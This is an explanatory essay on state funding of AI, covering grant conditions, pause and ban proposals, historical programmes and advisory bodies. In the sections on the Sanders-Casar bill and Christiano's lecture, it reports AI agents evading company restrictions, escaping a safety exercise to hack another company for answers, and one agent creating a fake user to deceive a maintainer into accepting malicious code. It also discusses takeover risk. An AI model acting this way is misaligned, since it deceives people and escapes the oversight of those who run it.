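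The ministry could use conditions on grants and contracts to require its supplier to report serious failures, let outside researchers test the system, and hand over the data in a format that a competitor could use. The data requirement directly reduces lock-in. If the programme had an expiry date, its supporters would have to win a vote to continue it, rather than critics having to win one to end it.

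Companies invest less, or ask for more money, if public support may end in three years. An expiry date would also weaken the guaranteed public payments that the European gigafactories rely on to attract investors. Governments also learn little from staged payments about effects that take fifteen years to appear. Such payments protect a government better against a bad contract than against a slow change in the job market or in political power, so some people also want a fixed share of the money to go to studying long-term effects.

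### The Human Genome Project's fixed share

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003, is the best-known case of a research programme spending a fixed share of its budget on studying its social consequences. James Watson, who first led the American project, promised in 1988 to spend part of the budget this way. The two American agencies in charge, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, set aside between 3% and 5% of their annual genome budgets for research on "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI). In 1993 Congress required the NIH genome centre to spend at least 5% of its budget on this research.

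The American part of the project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, so a share of 3% to 5% comes to roughly $80 million to $135 million. The money paid for studies of privacy, genetic testing, and discrimination by employers and insurers. The agencies did not delay sequencing until these ELSI studies were ready, so the assessment took place alongside the science.

Critics doubted that this research could influence policy. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1992 that the programme had no adequate way to turn its findings into policy and called for an independent body to do so. Others objected that scholars who depended on the genome budget were unlikely to question the project, and some joked that the programme mainly created jobs for bioethicists. Genus and Stirling mention later efforts to overcome ELSI's limitations by involving the public more actively.

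The record on discrimination supports both the programme and its critics. ELSI researchers identified the risk of genetic discrimination early and helped develop proposals to prevent it. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 1995, but Congress did not pass the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act until 2008, five years after the project ended. The act covers employment and health insurance, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. Because researchers had identified the risk well before the law passed, the main delay was political. Spending a similar share of AI funding on such research would probably produce useful knowledge, but someone with power over the budget or the law would have to be required to respond to it.

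The same share would be large by the standards of current AI policy. Three to five percent of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion would be $150 million to $250 million, between five and ten times the 2027 budget request for the federal office that tests advanced models. The amount would be smaller if the percentage applied only to the programme's cash.

In a 2024 *Science* paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Other advocates focus more on the terms of funding. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023), by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik, describes conditions that governments can attach to support for companies, such as affordable access to the product, a share of the profits or a duty to reinvest them. The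 AI Now Institute, an American research group, has argued for public-interest conditions on European AI funding. None of these proposals requires a government to stop funding AI.

### From a pause to a ban

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders' Senate office. The signatories wanted developers to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit.

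No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched an AI company of his own that year. Governments did respond to the wider concern about AI safety. Britain held an international summit in November 2023, and both Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, although the letter was only one of several pressures on them. Sanders' office also collected later remarks by industry leaders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. Such statements commit them to little while nobody can arrange or verify a joint pause, but they suggest that some developers continue because they expect their rivals to.

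Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms human thinking in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would permanently ban such systems and pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

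The bill's sponsors say developers have already lost control of some systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from Bernie Sanders' Senate office, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment. The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and argue that the law should require them to keep those promises.

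Only the pause is a form of "assess first", because it ends once the department can judge the technology, whereas no assessment could lift the ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, makes a similar distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The sponsors respond to the worry about acting alone by saying that the bill would also make international agreements against superintelligence an aim of American policy. It would take years to find out whether other countries would agree.

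The bill's wording causes further trouble. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. A law that covers existing products goes well beyond stopping superintelligence. This is a stronger objection than the libertarian magazine's complaint that the bill punishes systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done, which would apply to any precaution, including a safety test for a new drug. Because the ban covers funding, it could also turn some public research grants into offences.

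Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI, and hoped it might attract some Republicans.

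### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he warned in the first lecture of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world, and that people could no more stop them than one citizen could stop the American military. He put the odds of a takeover at about even if development continues as fast as possible.

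A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he estimated the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He was speaking as a private citizen. These figures are an expert's judgement, not the output of a model that others can check. Part of the evidence is how current systems behave. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a case from Christiano's lecture in which an AI agent, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, posted malicious code and created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. The case shows that an AI agent can deceive people to complete a task, but a takeover would require far greater abilities.

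Christiano asks for less than Sanders and Casar do. He wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, he argues, an adversary could steal the algorithms and race ahead whenever an American laboratory slowed down for safety. He admits that few people share this view. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

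Christiano recommends caution because he has predicted a specific harm, whereas Collingridge recommended it because a young technology's harms are unpredictable. Both worry about decisions that people cannot correct. A takeover is the extreme case, so anyone who takes a 10% risk of one seriously has little reason to rely on learning from the mistake.

### Opposing the money and opposing the technology

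One can oppose public funding for AI without opposing AI. Reason (2026) criticised an earlier proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction, but approved of its ban on taxpayer subsidies for AI companies. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop new construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.

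Sanders opposes some of the technology but supports a public share in the industry's gains. In June 2026 he proposed a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Christiano's pause would apply to the laboratories' research, whoever pays for it, and would still allow public spending on security.

The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. Ending American public spending on AI would do little to slow the leading companies, which are privately funded, and could deprive independent safety researchers of funds. Addressing the risk of an AI takeover requires rules that bind private laboratories, while keeping hospitals and tax offices from becoming dependent on one supplier requires conditions on public contracts. A ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent that dependence.

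## The case against state funding, and the record of earlier state AI programmes

Opponents of state funding think officials know too little about AI for governments to invest in it at all, and doubt that more study or practice would change this. Their case is strongest against grants to companies, shareholdings and subsidised data centres. It is weaker against a tax office buying software for its own use, because the office has to do its work somehow and its staff know that work better than outsiders do.

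### Knowledge that no ministry can collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek supplied the main argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an essay against central planning. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which customer is about to leave. Much of it changes before anyone could report it to a planner. Prices let people act on it anyway. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin raises its price, and thousands of firms then use less tin without needing to know why the price rose.

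A ministry that wanted to fund AI for haulage companies would need to know which tasks the models do reliably, which dispatchers would trust them, and how soon new chips will make current ones obsolete. It invites proposals, so it relies on what applicants choose to tell it. Software companies learn these things by trying to sell a product, and those that guess wrong lose money and stop.

Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might handle scientific knowledge best, though somebody would still have to choose them. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he preferred many independent sources of research money to a single authority, so that unorthodox researchers could find a backer. His argument therefore counts much more strongly against a national champion in language models than against hundreds of small research grants. It also depends on prices, which don't exist for the spillovers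 that justify public research.

Private investors cannot foresee employment in 2050 either. Hayek argued that they correct their mistakes faster than governments do, but they only have to correct mistakes that cost them money. A company that profits from a system while other people bear the harm has no financial reason to stop. Leaving AI to the market may produce better products, but it does not resolve concerns about long-term effects.

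Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied similar reasoning in August 2025, when the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. He warned that politics would increasingly drive Intel's decisions and that other companies might feel pressure to buy its chips. By the end of the year Intel's shares had risen well above the price the government paid. That gain is consistent with Lincicome's warning, because customers buying chips to please the government would also push up the share price.

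### Suppliers who advise the buyer

Officials who cannot judge a technology have to ask someone who can, and in AI that is often a company with something to sell. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to bend government intervention to their own benefit, because each company has a lot at stake and each member of the public has very little. For example, a €1 billion subsidy shared equally among ten companies is worth €100 million to each and costs each of 50 million taxpayers €20, so the companies have far more reason to lobby for it than taxpayers have to lobby against it.

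In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. OpenAI knew far more than the Treasury about whether companies would build the data centres without the credit.

Ending the subsidies would give suppliers one less thing to lobby for, but they could still lobby over export rules, building permits and safety law. Ending them would also take money from university researchers, who are among the few people able to contradict the suppliers in public.

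### Crowding out

Public money crowds out private money when it pays for something a company would have bought itself, or raises the price of that thing for everyone else. Suppose a company would buy C$800,000 of cloud computing without help, but buys C$1 million when a government scheme pays half the bill. The state would pay C$500,000 for C$200,000 of extra computing.

The evidence on how often public funding displaces private research spending is mixed. Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that one American programme of research grants to small firms displaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed a range of studies the same year and found displacement in only about a third of them.

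Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that part of any increase in a research budget goes into higher pay for the same scientists, because the supply of scientists grows slowly. He estimated that ignoring this made the benefits of American research spending look 30% to 50% too large. AI specialists, advanced processors and connections to the electricity grid are scarce now, but American public spending on AI is probably too small compared with private investment to raise their prices much. A small country with one good cluster of AI researchers has more reason to worry that a state project will hire them away from its start-ups.

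### Buying at the top of a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay prices that future earnings cannot justify. Governments tend to buy late, because budgets take a year or more to pass and pass most easily when enthusiasm is high. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Two months later the Bank of England warned that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown.

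That November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance data centres, and then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Altman agreed that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions, though he thought it might make sense for governments to build and own their own computing infrastructure.

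A state that owns its computing still has to worry about when it buys. If computing becomes 30% cheaper every year, €1 billion buys about twice as much after two years. But a government cannot simply wait for a crash, because crashes are hard to time. Alan Greenspan, who ran the American central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and technology shares rose for another three years. The risk of a bubble is a good reason to lease equipment or buy it in stages, and to avoid guaranteeing a company's debts, but it has little bearing on a grant that pays a researcher's salary.

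### The Lighthill report

Governments have backed AI before and later withdrawn support. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work. Edinburgh, one of the two leading centres, wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent opinion.

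Lighthill promised only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and conversation (*Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973). Agar found the bill for this work in the archives, and it came to £491.40 for 39 days at £12.60 a day (*What is science for?*, 2020).

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He thought advanced automation and computer models of the brain had made respectable progress, but that the work meant to link them, on robots and general problem-solving programs, had failed. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at every step, it faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 10 billion after ten, so a much faster computer can look only a little further ahead. He found that programs succeeded only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem.

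The council published the report with replies. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own aim of finding the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour. McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill.

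A later introduction to the work of Lighthill and colleagues describes "a massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale. Lighthill recommended no specific sums, so it is hard to separate the cuts he caused from cuts the council would have made anyway. Agar also shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this steering quite strong. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish. In the same year, Needham and a colleague advised the council's successor to upgrade Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

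Many of Lighthill's forecasts were right. He looked 25 years ahead and refused to speculate beyond 2000, and by then nobody had built the general learning systems he thought remote. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it relied on fast search and human chess knowledge, much as he had described. He wrongly thought machines had no prospect of reading handwriting. In the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. These programs learn from examples through layers of simple connected units.

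The larger gains came after the period his forecast covered. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's leading models, began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who wrote one of the published replies. Hinton later made his career in North America.

This case is a problem for people who want assessment first, since a broadly accurate forecast still led a government away from a field that became important. They can fairly answer that one outsider working for 39 days, with a hint from the funder, is a poor model of assessment. The case is also a problem for opponents of state funding, because the next major British effort in AI was another public programme, which suggests that private money had not filled the gap.

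### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced in 1981 that it would develop computers able to understand speech, reason and explain their conclusions. The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them, and planned to run it on many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the project's cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. MITI had expected the eight participating companies to match its money, but *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) reports that they sent only researchers, at the government's expense.

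The project's planners set exact goals for the hardware but were vague about what the computers would do. In a draft review of a book on the project, McCarthy (1983) described its central idea, "knowledge information processing", as non-committal about specific performance. But MITI had told the finance ministry that it would build a machine with 1,000 processors.

The three largest machines that Japan's Fifth Generation project exhibited in June 1992 had 256 processors each. NEC, one of the participating companies, left its logo off the equipment it exhibited. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a *New York Times* story from that month reporting that the Japanese government was offering the software free to anyone who wanted it. Neural networks had begun to look more promising by the mid-1980s, but the project's plan did not include them.

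The project had the kind of checkpoints that advocates of staged funding recommend. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, managers were to plan each of the three stages at the end of the previous one, and the budget was to depend on results. Yet Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought that the project's fixed phases, milestones and promised hardware had prevented it from changing direction. Reviewers who check only whether a team has met its plan will not find out that the plan is out of date.

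Many foreign researchers judged the project more kindly than the newspapers did. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, argued that its subtler success was training a generation of computer scientists, though Tick had worked at the project's institute on a visitor's grant. Ray counts 184 researchers at the institute over ten years, all under 35. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintain that the aim was basic research for the world's benefit and never industrial competitiveness. This claim is hard to reconcile with the planners' hopes of using "machines for the 1990s" to raise office productivity.

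Another evaluation, *FGCS Assessment* (1992), argues that ten years is not long in basic research. More than thirty years later, parallel processing has become essential to AI, but the leading systems are neural networks rather than logic programs.

MITI had done better when it was catching up. Between 1976 and 1980 it paid ¥30 billion of the ¥72 billion cost of a project on dense memory chips, and Japanese companies became world leaders in making them. American companies had already shown which technology worked, so MITI didn't have to guess. Even then, one scholar Ray quotes thought the companies would probably have made the same advances anyway, only later.

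Most governments that fund their own language models today are also catching up, which makes Hayek's problem easier for them. They face a risk closer to that of SIGMA, a ¥25 billion software project that MITI organised in 1985. Its programming tools had no significant advantage over those already on sale, and almost nobody bought them.

### Strategic Computing

The Fifth Generation announcement alarmed other governments, and Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed it. The American programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the products meant to attract the armed services: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and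 battle management software for the Navy.

Congress and the armed services heard a military case for the programme, but Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that its originator, Robert Kahn of DARPA, also conceived it as a source of patronage for fellow computer scientists. The plan still set testable targets. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, one target was to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place.

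DARPA's autonomous vehicle and pilot's associate did not succeed as complete systems, and the agency retreated to separate problems such as vision and speech. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* says that most of the equipment programme's money went on computers that were essentially obsolete within a couple of years. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, calls the results mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of the goals.

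Some of the work eventually proved useful. Carnegie Mellon University built self-driving vans with DARPA's support, and in 1989 Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer one from camera images. Driverless taxis reached the public about thirty years later. By DARPA's own estimate, DART, a logistics planning program used in the 1991 Gulf War, alone repaid three decades of the agency's investment in AI.

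Officials might have called the programme a failure in 1993 and could call it a bargain today, but they could not say how much of the later success depended on it. A team in Munich was also building self-driving vans with public money in the 1980s.

Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* contrasts the huge sums DARPA spent on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. The contrast supports Hayek's argument less than it first appears to, because Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments pay for, and the web runs on internet protocols that Kahn helped design with DARPA's money. The web is better evidence for giving able researchers some freedom than for ending public funding.

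### The Alvey Programme

Britain launched the five-year Alvey Programme in 1983, partly out of fear of the Japanese project, which later missed its targets. The programme cost £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million, and supported about 200 joint projects between companies and universities. Its main purpose was to make the British computer industry more competitive. It also restored funding for British AI, a decade after the scepticism of Lighthill, an outsider to the field, had helped persuade funders to leave it.

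Ray, who helped to evaluate Alvey, argues that Western governments misread the Japanese record. Ministers believed that Japanese companies had caught up with American ones by doing research together, but in most of MITI's projects the companies divided up the work, did it separately and shared little. Alvey's designers expected partners to exchange a great deal of knowledge, and withheld funds until all of them had signed an agreement on who would own the results. Many projects started late because lawyers were still negotiating these agreements.

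The evaluators found that Alvey had strengthened research and built lasting links between universities and industry. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that European universities and companies had very little contact before then. The evaluators called competitiveness "the major disappointment". British companies lost market share during the programme, and several large ones came wholly or partly under foreign ownership. The evaluators concluded that research grants alone could not rescue an industry whose companies lacked patient investors and paid too little attention to customers.

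Alvey's outcome is a warning to governments that now fund AI research in the hope of creating national suppliers. It is a weaker argument against funding research for its own sake, because Alvey's research went fairly well. The programme also shows a risk in the rivalry argument, because a government that copies a competitor it fears can copy the competitor's mistakes, or something the competitor never did.

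### When private money was scarce

In the 1970s and 1980s governments paid for much of the world's AI research, so their mistakes could redirect the field. Public money covered the whole of the Fifth Generation project and 57% of Alvey. Today private money dominates, at least in the United States. A report like Lighthill's in 1973 could still close university laboratories, but it could not stop the industry. If a ministry backed the wrong design, companies would still be trying dozens of others. Withdrawing public money or spending it badly would therefore do less damage to AI than it did in the 1970s and 1980s.

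Four famous programmes are also an unrepresentative sample. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that AI insiders, mostly Americans, wrote most of the field's history. A list that began with the ARPANET, the DARPA network that preceded the internet, would make governments look better. None of the four programmes put AI into wide enough use to affect employment or the distribution of political power, so they are evidence of whether officials can choose research, but not of whether officials can foresee its consequences.

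Expertise did not prevent errors in these programmes. Kahn was one of the leading computer scientists of the period. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the Fifth Generation project, came from MITI's own Electrotechnical Laboratory. Lighthill had no such background, but he consulted about 50 people, including most of the leading figures in AI. In each case it was unclear which approach would eventually work, and even the specialists disagreed.

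## The case for paying for expertise, and what advisory bodies have achieved

Advocates of in-house expertise accept that governments will invest in AI, and want part of the money to pay for technical staff and studies of AI's effects. In-house experts could test products, write better contracts and notice harm early, even though they would be no surer than the specialists of the 1980s about which approach to AI will succeed. A technical team that costs €2 million a year and reviews €100 million of AI contracts pays for itself if it keeps the government from wasting 2% of that money.

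Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early version of this case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that laws take years to write while AI changes in months, and that companies know far more about AI than governments do. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI, as they already do for inflation. Officials would test systems in use for faults and bias, follow research to see which abilities were improving fastest, and record AI's effects on society. The work could begin with small pilot projects.

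Monitoring can help officials notice an effect of AI sooner after its first signs appear, which is useful only if the effect is still reversible by then. It cannot show what AI will do in 2050.

### Jones's calculation

Whittlestone and Clark did not say how much governments should spend, but the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates an amount for the most extreme risk, human extinction, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American agencies place on one life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP, if the spending removes the whole risk. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which carried a mortality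 risk of about 0.3%.

Money may not remove the whole risk, so Jones built a model in which it removes only part. If society spends *x*, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In his baseline, he assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of it removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

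Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that recommended spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but was zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work. Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

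The 15.8% figure seems inconsistent with Jones's inputs. Over ten years it adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, yet he calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The March 2025 version of the model appears to include the benefits of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one. If it included the cost of all ten, the baseline inputs would justify no spending, and justifying 15.8% would require a 10% risk of extinction. Some experts do put the risk that high. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these answers were not for the next ten years alone.

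Jones's simpler arithmetic still holds. One percent of GDP is about $860 per American a year, or $17,200 over twenty years. At $10 million a life, that is worth spending if it lowers each person's chance of dying by about 0.17 percentage points. Nobody has shown that safety spending would achieve this, and Jones's inputs for its effectiveness are assumptions. Much smaller budgets would be worthwhile with much smaller reductions in risk.

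### The British package of October 2026

The British government acted on part of this position in its October 2026 Budget. The chancellor, John Healey, announced more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The main items below come from that article and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

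| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100m laboratory | £165m |
| AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | £120m |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | £60m |
| Unit to detect and respond to rogue AI agents | £40m |
| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils | £24m |
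| Research on how AI will change jobs and industry | £10m a year |

The AI Security Institute receives about 17% of the total. A year of research on jobs comes to 1.4%, less than half of the at least 3% that the Human Genome Project set aside for studying its social effects. Security receives about two-thirds of the package, but much of that money will build and run AI tools, such as the Cyber Shield's software agents, rather than fund research on AI's effects. Research on jobs is the only item clearly aimed at slow changes in society, and none of the listed items is for studying how AI shifts political power.

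The £10 million a year for research on jobs is small beside Britain's other commitments. In the 2025 spending review, Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the AI Security Institute and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Out-Law News. She later announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technologies, as reported in Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader*. BusinessCloud reports almost £500 million in backing for a state unit that invests in AI companies. These sums may overlap and cover different periods, so they can't simply be added together, but a year of the jobs research funding equals 0.4% of the £2.5 billion package.

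Jones's reasoning makes the institute's £120 million easy to defend. It costs each British resident about £1.70. British transport officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the money is well spent if it lowers each resident's chance of dying by about one in a million. Finding one serious flaw in time could be enough. Whether governments act on what such bodies find is a harder question.

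### The Office of Technology Assessment

The longest American test of paying for expertise was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. It produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work. Some requests got a quick answer, while others led to studies costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

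For a large study, OTA's staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups, commissioned papers and sent drafts to many reviewers. The final report usually set out several policies and their likely consequences without recommending one. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office stayed neutral because it served both parties and needed the support of both. The drawback was that legislators could quote whichever option suited a position they had already taken.

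OTA's 1983 study of lie detectors probably changed a decision. The Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests much more widely on federal employees with access to secrets. OTA reviewed the research within months and found some evidence that the tests worked in criminal investigations, but very little that they worked for screening employees. Congress held up the plan, the administration suspended it, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned against the tests, so OTA's study was not the only influence.

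OTA had less success with missile defence. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter thought a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base government policy on. When the Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper, OTA asked outside reviewers to check it and then stood by it. Congress kept funding the programme, though it gave less than Reagan requested, and some Republicans came to regard the office as hostile.

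*The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) is closer to today's concerns about AI. OTA examined how employers used computers to count keystrokes, time telephone calls and compare workers' speed, and found that American law gave employees little protection. Senator Paul Simon later proposed a law requiring employers to tell workers about monitoring, but Congress did not pass it. As with genetic discrimination, politicians did not act on a problem that researchers had identified in good time, so more foresight would not have helped much.

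Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising smaller government, and cutting Congress's own staff was a way to start. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) said that its big reports arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, that other bodies did similar work, and that the office leaned towards the Democrats. Newt Gingrich, the new speaker of the House, preferred members to consult scientists directly. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried to save OTA, but Congress stopped its funding and it closed in September 1995. It had cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money.

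Legislators closed OTA mainly to save money and make a political point, so the closure is weak evidence that its work was poor. It is stronger evidence that advisers need protection from the people they advise. A board with equal numbers from each party kept the office balanced for two decades, but could not save it once the majority wanted a symbolic cut. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

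### Auditors in Washington and assessors in Berlin

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, took over part of OTA's role in 2019. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Its great advantage is the auditors' legal right to see agencies' records, which lets them check what a department bought and whether it works. But the team has no board of legislators to choose subjects and defend the results, and audits mostly cover programmes that already exist. It is therefore better placed to judge the spending than to study AI's effects on society over decades.

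Germany's parliament kept the kind of office that Congress closed. Researchers in Karlsruhe run it under contract, and a parliamentary committee with members from all the parties chooses the subjects. The office published a study of generative AI, which produces text and images, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. This shows that parliamentary assessment doesn't have to be slow, at least when it surveys existing knowledge. The study's effect is harder to judge, because the European Union, not the German parliament, wrote the main AI law that Germany follows.

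### Institutes that test models

OTA's staff read documents and interviewed people, whereas the new AI institutes run experiments on the technology itself. In 2023, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Its researchers try to get advanced models to help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, look for ways around the safeguards, and observe how AI agents behave when given a task and few restrictions. The invented-user case in Christiano's lecture came from this work.

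The government exempted the institute from normal civil service pay limits so that it could compete for staff. This probably explains much of its success in hiring, though companies can still offer shares that no government can match. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, the then technology secretary called the institute's technical expertise a "huge advantage" for Britain.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and directed it more towards national security and industry standards. The administration requested $27 million for CAISI in 2027, which is more than OTA's last budget in nominal dollars but well below it after adjusting for inflation.

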